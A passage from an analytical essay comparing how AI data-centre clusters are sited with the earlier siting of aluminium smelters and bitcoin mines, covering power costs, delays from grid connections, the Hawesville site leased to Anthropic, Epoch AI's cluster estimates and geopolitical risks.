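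Total capacity is a better guide. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) reproduces Cambridge figures that put China at 70.9 exahashes a second in May, or 44 per cent of the total. (An exahash is a billion billion guesses.) The rest of the world therefore had about 90, which rose to about 121 by August as containers of machines reached their destinations. That increase was equal to two-fifths of what China had lost. By December the network had almost fully recovered. Some of the new capacity came from newly made machines, so the figures set an upper limit on how fast the old ones moved.

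The data also comes from only a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their rewards), which together covered about a third of the network, and miners can disguise their computers' locations. China's reported share jumped from zero in August to 22 per cent in September, too quickly for anyone to have built new sites. The Cambridge researchers think that many miners had never stopped and had hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. The ban drove out a large part of the industry, but a substantial part stayed and operated illegally.

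Cryptocurrency miners could hide by spreading their machines over many small sites, some of them off the grid. A training cluster that draws hundreds of megawatts in one place would be much harder to conceal.

### Kazakhstan runs short of power

Kazakhstan borders China, had cheap coal power and at first welcomed crypto miners. By early 2022 registered miners were using more than 600 megawatts and unregistered ones another 340, according to the energy minister's figures in The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. Together they used more power than the Tomago smelter in Australia. Most of that demand had appeared within a year or two, but the minister admitted that new generating capacity would take years.

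The grid could not meet the demand. One mining company, Xive, closed a site for lack of steady power, and Fortune (2021) reported in November that some miners were already leaving for Russia and the United States. According to a memo seen by CoinDesk, the national grid operator cancelled the supply to all miners from 24 January 2022 to the end of the month. A blackout still hit parts of the country on the 25th. The government also raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators, and many miners left over the following months.

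Bitcoin mines were easier to curtail than smelters. A long power cut can ruin a smelter's pots, but a mine only loses earnings until the power returns, and it employs very few people. Mining machines are also easy to move, so Kazakhstan could not count on keeping the industry once it had made staying more expensive.

The industry kept growing in the United States. At the end of 2021, Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of American mining. The Cambridge researchers suggest that miners chose these states for their relatively cheap electricity, space in existing facilities and friendly laws. In Fox Business' *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub*, Alexander Neumueller, the 2025 survey's lead author, also credits American capital markets. The appeal of existing facilities supports the second prediction, that computing goes where it can get power soonest, because miners earn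 nothing until their machines are running.

Cheap power alone doesn't easily explain the migration. Russia had vast energy reserves and a border with China, so it should have gained at least as much as Kazakhstan did, but its measured capacity fell by about a third between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge researchers point to political risk, because Russia's central bank was campaigning to outlaw mining. The effects of power price and connection time are harder to separate, because the places that took the most machines generally had both cheap electricity and somewhere to connect them.

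Bitcoin mining is mobile, but it did not spread evenly across countries either. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) reports that the top three countries still had about 66 per cent of the hash rate in the second quarter of 2026. It also describes AI companies competing for the substations that miners use. Some bitcoin companies now build AI sites on their own land.

Bitcoin mining is not a test of the prediction about chip controls, because no government decided which countries could buy mining machines. A miner who left China could ship the machines to any country that allowed their import. AI hardware is also harder to move, because the racks in a cluster have to work together, while each mining computer works on its own.

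## How much does the price of electricity matter to an AI cluster?

Electricity makes up more than 80 per cent of a bitcoin miner's cash operating costs and about 40 per cent of the cost of making aluminium, so both industries had good reason to look for cheap power. For an AI cluster, the share is probably about 7 per cent. That estimate is based on Hawesville, Kentucky, where a cluster will soon use a former smelter's grid connection.

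### One connection, two industries

When Century Aluminum closed its 482-megawatt smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022, it blamed the rise in natural gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine (Plautz 2026, *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*). Kentucky's governor then helped Century win a federal grant, expecting the company to build its next smelter in the state. Century chose Oklahoma, where the average electricity price in 2024 was the fourth lowest of any state, while Kentucky's was the twelfth lowest.

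In February 2026 Century sold its old Kentucky site to TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that now builds data centres. Five months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leased the planned campus for 20 years (TeraWulf, 2026). The AI developer was taking over a site that Century had left partly to get cheaper power in Oklahoma. Oklahoma also offered a river port and public incentives, but state officials there call the price of electricity a key selling point.

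TeraWulf paid $200 million in cash and gave Century a 6.8 per cent stake in the project. The whole purchase cost about $302 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. TeraWulf is demolishing the smelter, so it paid mainly for the land, a working substation and five high-voltage lines.

According to TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026), TeraWulf will spend $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion on buildings and permanent infrastructure, and Anthropic will spend about $10 billion on computing equipment. TeraWulf expects to employ 95 people to operate the site, where the smelter had more than 600 workers. Anthropic may need up to 95 more, but even then investment would exceed $70 million per permanent job, compared with about $4 million at the smelter planned for Oklahoma.

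### The yearly power bill

The power agreement does not fix a price for electricity, but TeraWulf's tax estimates imply a price of about $55 per megawatt-hour if it runs at 482 megawatts all year. It expects a 3 per cent school tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year and the state's 6 per cent sales tax to raise about $14 million. Each figure implies purchases of about $233 million a year, which would cover 4.22 million megawatt-hours.

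That price is calculated from rounded figures. It would be about $61 if the cluster averaged 90 per cent of its maximum load, as in the contract's sample bill. It would also be about $61 at full load if the tax estimates left out transmission charges and the utilities' margins, which together come to at least $26 million a year. In every case, electricity for Anthropic's cluster will cost well above the $40 or so that a new smelter can afford.

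Rent is a much bigger expense. The lease is worth about $19 billion over 20 years, an average of $950 million a year. Data Center Frontier cautions that the yearly amount will vary, because rent on each part of the campus starts when that part opens and the contract includes rent increases. The computing equipment costs even more, at $2 billion a year before interest if Anthropic replaces it after five years.

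| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $2,000 million | 63% |
| Rent | $950 million | 30% |
| Electricity | $233 million | 7% |
| Total | $3,183 million | 100% |

The table leaves out the cost of the buildings because the rent already covers it. It also assumes that Anthropic pays for electricity on top of the rent, which TeraWulf did not make clear when it announced the lease. On an earnings call that summer, TeraWulf (2026) told investors that it aims for a profit margin of about 85 per cent on its leasing business. If the rent at Hawesville also covered $233 million of electricity, the margin there could not exceed about 75 per cent, so Anthropic probably pays for its power separately. If it doesn't, electricity's share of the total rises only to 8 per cent.

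Other assumptions make a little more difference. A company that owned the whole site and spread $4 billion of building costs over 20 years would spend about 10 per cent of its total on power. Analysts at the broker Bernstein expect higher building costs of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of computing, according to The Block's *Bernstein reaffirms TeraWulf Outperform rating*. For the 401 megawatts that Anthropic has leased, that would be $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion, which would barely change the result. Electricity's share would fall if the calculation included interest on the equipment, or if the equipment cost more than the $10 billion TeraWulf expects its tenant to spend.

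### What happens if the price doubles

Suppose a smelter still stood at Hawesville and paid the same $55 a megawatt-hour. It would make about 281,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, using 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. If electricity were 40 per cent of its costs, as Seo estimates for the industry, it would spend $350 million a year on everything else.

| | Smelter | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at $55 per megawatt-hour | $233 million | $233 million |
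| All other costs | $350 million | $2,950 million |
| Total | $583 million | $3,183 million |
| Total with electricity at $110 | $817 million | $3,417 million |
| Increase | 40% | 7% |

Raising the price of electricity from $55 to $110 a megawatt-hour would add $825 to the smelter's cost per tonne, taking it from about $2,070 to $2,900. Century expected aluminium to sell for about $3,150 a tonne in late 2026, so an existing plant could stay open, but nobody would build a new one. The Aluminum Association estimates that a new smelter costs at least $8,000 per tonne of annual capacity. The owner would recover that in a little over seven years at the lower electricity price and more than thirty at the higher one, before interest. The tariff on imported metal would shorten both periods for an American smelter, but only while it lasted.

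This arithmetic is consistent with Seo's comparison of $40 per megawatt-hour for a new smelter with $115 for a data centre. At $115, Anthropic's total costs at Hawesville would be about 8 per cent higher than at $55. At the same price, a smelter would pay $1,725 for the electricity to make each tonne of aluminium. SAFE, which published Seo's comparison, campaigns for domestic aluminium, but the Hawesville figures support the same conclusion and come from a data-centre company trying to reassure Kentucky's officials.

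Paying $40 per megawatt-hour instead of $115 would still save a cluster the size of Hawesville about $317 million a year. If two sites could open on the same day and were otherwise equal, a developer would take the cheaper one. The prediction that clusters go where power is cheapest fails only if sites differ in something worth more than that saving.

### What a year's delay costs

Getting power sooner can be worth more than getting it at a lower price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre over 12 years, including the costs of construction, chips, power and taxes, and the income from selling computing. In the model, the project is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose if a single factor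 changed.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| State withdraws typical tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

A one-year delay costs about a quarter more than a doubling of the electricity price throughout the project's life. A three-month delay costs as much as a 40 per cent rise in the price. The United Arab Emirates and the United States rank highest of the ten countries in the model, largely because projects there start soonest.

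Delay is expensive because a data centre earns so much once it opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips takes in nearly $200 million a month at current prices. If the site draws 100 megawatts in total, that is about $2,700 per megawatt-hour, compared with $210 for a smelter selling aluminium at $3,150 a tonne. A delay costs the owner much less than the revenue missed while waiting, because most of that revenue arrives later and the owner can also put off buying the chips. But money already spent on land and construction earns nothing in the meantime, and lenders may want to renegotiate.

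An AI developer has another reason to hurry, because getting the chips sooner lets it train a better model sooner, win customers and use the model to help develop the next one. This advantage is harder to price than rent or electricity, and it depends on what competitors do. Getting the chips a few months earlier might therefore be worth far more to Anthropic than to a company that only rents out computers.

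The model's ranking of costs deserves more trust than its exact figures. The model relies mainly on public data, and its conclusions are presented as tentative. Its losses also rise unevenly with delay. The first six months cost $353 million, the next six only $190 million and the six after that $334 million. A real project would be unlikely to lose money in that pattern, so it probably comes from the way the model handles time. Opening a year late would also cost less if customers paid much less for computing.

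TeraWulf's purchase of the Hawesville smelter site provides some independent evidence. For the site's 401 megawatts, the model's one-year delay would cost about $2.2 billion. TeraWulf paid $302 million for the site, which is less than the cost of two months' delay. If the existing connection saved even three months, the site was a bargain, and Century captured only a small part of the connection's value.

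The company is also developing a site in eastern Kentucky, called Muskie, that needs a new substation. It bought the site in May 2026 and expects the first electricity there in the last quarter of 2028, at least 29 months later (TeraWulf, 2026). At Hawesville, it expects to deliver the first computing space 17 to 22 months after the purchase. Both schedules are only plans, and the sites differ in size, since Muskie has a contract for 1,000 megawatts. But the planned wait is at least seven months longer at Muskie, which will also need finished buildings before a customer can use it.

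The Hawesville substation already has power, but the site still needs buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and reusing an old smelter doesn't shorten that work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average American project at 24 months from approval to running chips, only slightly longer than TeraWulf's schedule. A ready connection is most valuable where developers would otherwise face a long queue for the grid, and may save very little time where they can install gas turbines while the buildings go up.

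### What TeraWulf agreed to pay for power

A smelter company would probably have refused TeraWulf's power agreement, because it doesn't fix the price of electricity. Big Rivers, a cooperative that owns power stations and transmission lines in western Kentucky, will buy the cluster's electricity on the wholesale market run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. It will pass the cost on without a markup through Kenergy, the local distribution cooperative, so if the market price doubles, TeraWulf's bill for that electricity will double too. TeraWulf can ask Big Rivers to arrange a separate contract with a particular generator, but TeraWulf must pay all the costs.

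Big Rivers will not supply the cluster from the power stations that serve its existing customers, which avoids the problem Iceland's opposition raised in 1966. But another 482 megawatts of demand could still raise the wholesale price for other buyers in the region, and the agreement does not protect them from that.

The agreement lasts 15 years from the completion of construction and then renews for five years at a time. Either side can end it when a term expires, with two years' notice. Anthropic's lease runs for 20 years, with options for another ten, so the power agreement could end first. The cluster would probably still get electricity, because Kentucky law requires utilities to serve customers in their territory, but the terms might change.

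On top of the market price, TeraWulf will pay more than $10 million a year for transmission and more than $16 million in extra charges to the two cooperatives. It owes these fixed charges on its full 482-megawatt maximum even when it uses less, much as Iceland's smelter had to pay for a minimum amount of electricity. It can't ask to reduce that maximum until six years into the term, and the charge per kilowatt rises as the maximum falls. Big Rivers says it has lost about $40 million in transmission income since the smelter it served closed, so it needed a new customer, but it did not have to offer a discount to get one.

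The cooperatives also protected themselves against unpaid bills. TeraWulf must prepay for a year's generating capacity or provide security for it. It must also provide further security worth twice its highest expected monthly bill, which would be about $40 million based on the calculated $233 million a year. If the unpaid bills exceed the security, Big Rivers can send an invoice every day, and Kenergy can cut off the supply if TeraWulf doesn't pay by the next business day. Alusuisse, by comparison, had ten days to pay its Icelandic smelter's bill.

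TeraWulf also agreed to let the cooperatives cut the cluster's supply to protect the grid, after cutting supply to customers who already have interruptible contracts. In the most severe kind of grid emergency, they can cut the cluster's supply before that of homes, farms and other businesses. Unlike the contracts for New Zealand's Tiwai Point smelter, the agreement sets no payment for these cuts, but it lets TeraWulf join programmes that pay customers to use less power at busy times. Across its sites, the company received $14.1 million from such programmes in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.8 million in the second.

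In one clause, TeraWulf states that the rates and transmission service on offer were "a necessary factor" in its decision to come to Kentucky. The transmission lines are more likely to have attracted it than the rates, because most of the bill is a market price that Big Rivers can't lower.

Kentucky's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, approved the agreement on 21 August. Big Rivers had submitted it on 14 April, according to the commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026). In May the commission suspended it for an investigation that could have lasted until mid-October. TeraWulf asked for a faster decision, while residents told a public meeting in July that they feared higher bills, noise and pollution (WEKU, 2026). In approving the contract, the commission found that it offered "adequate protections" for other customers, according to News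 From The States. The commission must approve any later changes, and it told TeraWulf to submit studies of noise and air quality.

### When price would matter again

Electricity is a small part of the cost at Hawesville mainly because the computing equipment is expensive and soon wears out or becomes obsolete. The next table varies the price and life of the equipment while keeping the rent at $950 million a year and electricity at $55. The last column shows how much total costs would rise if the price of electricity doubled.

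| Price of equipment | Years in use | Electricity's share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 | 5% |
| $10 billion | 5 | 7% |
| $10 billion | 10 | 11% |
| $5 billion | 10 | 14% |
| Free | – | 20% |

Cheaper or longer-lasting chips would make the price of power matter more. But even if chips were free, electricity would make up only half as large a share of Anthropic's costs as it does of a smelter's, because Anthropic would still pay rent for data-centre buildings. Those buildings would also have to become much cheaper before an AI developer was as sensitive to power prices as an aluminium company.

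Owners would keep chips longer if new ones improved more slowly. That would probably affect inference before frontier training, because a company training a leading model wants the best chips it can get, but an older chip can still answer users' questions. Once its owner has paid for it, the decision to keep running it depends mainly on whether the income exceeds the cost of electricity and space. Old chips at expensive sites would be the first to shut down, as old smelters were.

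Electricity prices could also regain their influence on siting without any change in the chips. If grid connections became easy to get, sites would differ less in how soon they could get power, and developers would have more reason to compare prices. A wide enough price gap between sites would have the same effect. In the Carnegie model, a price rise of about 125 per cent costs as much as a one-year delay. Aluminium companies passed over the cheapest power in the 1960s, when prices varied little, but by 1982 Japanese smelters were paying at least three and a half times as much for power as Canadian ones. A gap that large would cost the data centre in the model more than an 18-month delay would.

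## Where have the largest AI clusters been built so far?

Most of the largest AI clusters are in the United States, although its electricity is far from the cheapest in the world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, and the remaining 18 per cent to all other countries combined. The American share of new computing rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

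### The largest sites

The five largest of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in late November 2026 were all in the United States. The table compares them with Huawei's site at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding power for cooling. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022.

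| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power running | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
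| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

The computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw about as much power as a smelter making 750,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because it uses Amazon's own chips, which provide less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's.

Companies often own clusters that other companies use. Amazon's New Carlisle campus serves Anthropic, and Oracle's Abilene campus serves OpenAI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

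The table covers only capacity already running, and the order changes if planned capacity is included. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be the largest site at full planned size, with 2,263 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). New Carlisle follows with 1,925 megawatts and a Stargate site in New Mexico with 1,750. Epoch AI expects all three to reach full planned size in 2028.

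Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely, but such plans can still be delayed. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reported foundation work at Saline Township in Michigan for a planned 1,400 megawatts of capacity, none of which was running yet.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

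Companies rarely publish the size of their clusters, so Epoch AI estimates it. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite pictures, then count the cooling units and fans outside the buildings. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the chips can draw. If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they instead multiply that number by the power each chip needs, which is more reliable.

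Epoch AI estimates computing capacity by working out which chips the owner was probably installing when the building opened, and it compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For Abilene, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts for the power of each building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Epoch AI's estimate of a site's IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. Colossus 2 could therefore plausibly have between 890 and 1,740 megawatts, and New Carlisle might be the larger site. New Carlisle ranked first in early November, when Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Even with errors of this size, Horinger would not be in the top five.

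Sites missing from the list are the larger source of uncertainty. The list covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Chinese sites are especially hard to find, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's older cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as a minimum.

Epoch AI estimates the national shares mainly from customs records, so they don't depend on finding every building. This is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Smuggling could distort the figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. If the customs figures missed all of these chips, China's true share would be about 15 per cent instead of 10, still far below America's.

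None of this shows where companies train their models. A single campus can run many jobs at once, and Epoch AI estimates the five frontier developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used to run other companies' models or to select posts and advertisements for social media. The large sites are where frontier training could happen, but their owners seldom reveal which ones are used for it.

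### Why the United States has so much

Cheap power explains little of the American lead in AI clusters. Most of the big buyers of chips are American, and AI companies can afford American electricity prices. Like aluminium companies in the 1960s, AI companies can turn down cheaper power abroad to stay near their lenders, contractors and customers.

Speed is another reason to stay in the United States. The largest American sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. If a company delayed a record-size cluster by a year to get cheaper electricity abroad, the cluster would open at less than half the size of the largest site by then.

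Companies also have to wait for chips, which were in short supply in 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on new AI computing. The shortage gives buyers another reason to choose sites where they know they can finish a building on time.

American companies need no export licence to use these chips at home, but that cannot fully explain where the largest clusters are. Companies in Britain, Germany and Japan, all close American allies, can buy advanced chips fairly freely, yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that these countries, once leading computing powers, now play only marginal roles. None of them has a company that buys chips on the scale of Microsoft or Meta. Clusters seem to be built in their owners' home countries, a pattern that none of the predictions about price, speed and permission quite captures.

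Electricity prices may have some influence on where clusters are built within the United States. Texas has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Electricity in Nebraska and Iowa costs less than the national average. But Oklahoma, where electricity is cheaper than in almost any other state, is not among the top five states.

### Horinger: plenty of power, too few good chips

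China has far more generating capacity than the United States, and Inner Mongolia has some of its cheapest electricity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures to show that Huawei's campus there has four large buildings with the dense cooling that AI chips need. Three were running by August 2026, and the fourth was due to open in December.

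Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity when they made the comparison, and is 5.5 per cent of the later figure in the table. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Weak chips account for part of the gap. Huawei's main chip at Horinger, the Ascend 910C, has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 have two and a half times the H100's performance. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

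Even then it would have less than a seventh of Colossus 2's computing power, and the rest of the gap comes from having fewer chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Together they would have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2, and Horinger had taken about 11 per cent of them by August. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls limit Huawei's output, partly by restricting its supply of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips.

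Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later, about as fast as in the United States, so slow construction is not the cause. The campus could also hold more chips. Epoch AI's estimates use a reported figure that about 24 per cent of the racks in the surrounding development zone are empty.

Chinese developers have less money to spend than American ones, so empty racks could also reflect a lack of customers. The country's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the smuggling of hundreds of thousands of chips into China strongly suggests that there is demand for more computing there. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow, as Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling.

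Cheap power influences where companies build inside China. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that companies are moving to Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, for its cheap land, cheap electricity and cool weather. One campus that opened there in August has a planned capacity of 2,000 megawatts. Global Times is a state-owned newspaper and presents the project as a national success, but it doesn't report how much capacity is already running. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

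In both aluminium and AI, companies that were going to build in China anyway chose the provinces with cheap power. Chinese smelters moved to Xinjiang and Yunnan for this reason. For AI companies, the supply of chips then limited how much they could build in the provinces they chose.

### The Gulf's large plans

The Gulf has none of the five largest sites on Epoch AI's lists, either running or planned, even though its states have gas, money and governments that can approve a project quickly. Those advantages help explain why the United Arab Emirates ranked so high in the Carnegie model, but power and speed do not seem to be enough to attract the largest clusters.

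In May 2025, during the same presidential tour that produced the plan for the Oklahoma smelter, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5,000-megawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is almost twice what Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would draw at full size, including cooling. But the first stage, due in 2026, would be only 200 megawatts, which is medium-sized by American standards.

The project needed US government approval for its chips, which fits the prediction that permission comes first. But a large data centre takes about two years to build, so this campus, announced in 2025, would have been small at the end of 2026 even without a licence requirement.

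Malaysia has had more success for its size. Epoch AI singles out two sites outside the United States, both in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Singapore has little land and restricts new data centres to save power, so developers built just over the border. Johor offered space and a quick connection close to an established market, although electricity was cheaper elsewhere.

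### Why the old hydropower regions have few large clusters

Iceland, Quebec and northern Norway attracted smelters with cheap hydropower. All three have cool climates, are politically stable and are friendly to the United States, so a buyer of American chips would have little trouble getting permission to use them there. However, they have already sold most of their power.

Iceland generates about 20 million megawatt-hours a year, and its smelters use roughly two-thirds of that. If Colossus 2 ran at 70 per cent of its capacity, which is typical for an AI data centre, its computing equipment would use about 7.6 million megawatt-hours a year, excluding cooling. That is more than the amount left for everyone else in the country. Iceland could host a cluster that size only by closing smelters or building more dams, and dams would take too long for a developer in a hurry.

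Quebec generates roughly ten times as much electricity as Iceland but no longer has a large surplus. The provincial government once gave smelters discounts, but applicants now want far more electricity than is available. Since 2023 the government has decided which industrial projects of five megawatts or more can connect to the grid. That November it divided 956 megawatts among 11 projects, including battery factories, which is less than Colossus 2 uses for its chips alone.

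Northern Norway has attracted a larger project. Its power is among the cheapest in Europe, partly because transmission lines cannot carry all of it south. In July 2025 the British data-centre company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik, which OpenAI presented as its first European Stargate project. Microsoft later signed a $6.2 billion contract for computing there. The site was planned to hold 100,000 recent Nvidia chips. If each is equivalent to two and a half H100s, Narvik would have about three times Horinger's computing power. Cheap hydropower can evidently still attract a developer where some remains unsold and good chips are available, but Narvik would have only about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power.

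The American Pacific Northwest also attracted data centres after its smelters closed. Google opened one in 2006 at The Dalles, an Oregon town on the Columbia River whose smelter had closed, and other companies followed it to the region. Most of these sites began as ordinary cloud data centres, long before anyone needed a thousand megawatts in one place.

### A forecast from company documents

Oregon is also prominent in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts where Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will add data centres by 2030. The researchers collected company reports, government documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025. They used software to pick out the passages about each company's plans, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict where the company would expand.

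The researchers scored each region by multiplying the relevance of the passages about it by how positive their tone was. They then divided each score by the total for all regions to get a probability. For example, if there were only two regions and their passages were equally relevant, but the tone was twice as positive for one, that region would get a probability of 67 per cent and the other 33 per cent.

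Chen and colleagues expect North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region to have more than 90 per cent of the six companies' AI computing. In their middle scenario, data centres in each of Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland would use more than 15 million megawatt-hours a year by 2030. That could be nearly half of the electricity generated in Ireland, but would be less than a tenth of that generated in Texas.

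The method has serious weaknesses as a guide to where clusters go. Companies write enthusiastically about places for many reasons, and a corpus full of sustainability reports will make renewable energy look important whether or not it affects siting. Tone scores run from minus one to plus one, so the published formula could give a region with bad press a meaningless negative probability. The researchers compare their total for electricity use with a forecast by the International Energy Agency, but that comparison doesn't test whether the locations are right.

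The forecast also mixes AI clusters with older data centres. It divides the companies' existing electricity use among regions by the number of sites they already have in each, which helps explain why Oregon and Ireland rank so high. It leaves out every Chinese company and SpaceX, which owns the world's largest cluster. The study lists grid capacity, climate, tax breaks and renewable power among the attractions of the leading regions, but it cannot separate the effect of cheap electricity from that of a quick grid connection.

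### Old smelters for sale

Aluminium companies have noticed that their closed plants are valuable to data-centre developers. In early 2026, soon after Century sold its Hawesville site, Alcoa's chief executive, Bill Oplinger, told investors that the company was concentrating on ten sites that could suit data centres, all of them idle or running below capacity. He expected the first deal by the end of June and two more soon afterwards, according to AlCircle's *Alcoa follows Century in turning aluminium smelters into data centres*. Alcoa used to sell such sites for the best price it could get while limiting its remaining liabilities, but Oplinger said it now had to consider what each would be worth in an "AI world".

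The buyer of a smelter site gets its grid connection, but usually not its cheap power contract. For example, Alcoa closed its Massena East smelter in northern New York in 2014 but kept making aluminium at its other plant in the town. The state-owned New York Power Authority sells Alcoa cheap hydropower in return for promises about jobs at the working plant. A buyer of Massena East would have to apply for its own allocation, and a data centre with a hundred employees would have a weaker case than a smelter with several hundred.

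The bitcoin company Coinmint moved into the closed Massena plant in 2018 but did not inherit Alcoa's power contract. Bitcoin miners also took over land beside a former Alcoa smelter at Rockdale, Texas, and in January 2026 one of them, Riot Platforms, leased 25 megawatts there to the chip company AMD. As at Hawesville, the newcomers wanted the grid connection and did not need the smelter's old power discount.

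However, former smelters are unlikely to house the largest clusters because their grid connections are too small. The connection at Hawesville supplied one of America's larger smelters, but the 401 megawatts of computing that Anthropic has leased there is less than a third of what is already running at Colossus 2.

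## How do war and local opposition change where companies build?

Aluminium companies often turned down cheaper electricity to build in countries they trusted, because they could not move a smelter if a country became dangerous. The main exception was the Gulf, where smelters had cheap gas and ran for more than fifty years before Iran attacked two of them in March 2026. Iran also struck data centres in the region that month. In the United States, meanwhile, voters in dozens of towns turned against data centres.

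### Two protests in Iceland

Iceland's smelters met strong local opposition twice within a few months, with opposite results. In the eastern highlands, Landsvirkjun built a large dam at Kárahnjúkar to power a new Alcoa smelter. The national planning agency rejected the project in 2001 because of the environmental damage, but the environment minister overruled the agency. Protesters camped near the site, and in September 2006 thousands marched through Reykjavík to ask the government not to fill the reservoir. By then the dam was almost complete, and many people in the east wanted the jobs. The smelter opened in 2007.

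In March 2007, the Icelandic town of Hafnarfjörður voted on a plan to expand the Straumsvík smelter, which Alusuisse had built in the 1960s, from about 180,000 tonnes a year to 460,000. Residents rejected the plan by 88 votes out of more than 12,000, and the expansion never happened. The campaign against the Kárahnjúkar dam was much bigger, but the opponents in Hafnarfjörður could vote on the project before the company had spent the money. The town was also close to Reykjavík, where other work was easy to find.

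### The attacks on Gulf smelters

The war hurt Gulf smelters before any missile reached them. According to Zawya, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked it in late February 2026, and most Gulf producers, which make about 9 per cent of the world's aluminium, could not ship by their usual routes. In mid-March Aluminium Bahrain, which runs the world's largest single-site smelter, began shutting three production lines that made 19 per cent of its output, according to *Bahrain starts output cuts at world's top aluminum smelter* (Burton, 2026).

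On 28 March Iran struck that smelter and another at Al Taweelah, near Abu Dhabi, owned by Emirates Global Aluminium, the company planning the Oklahoma plant. Two workers were hurt at each site. Aris (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on Gulf aluminium plants raise supply concerns* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the plants had links to the American military. The strikes followed attacks on Iran's own steel plants.

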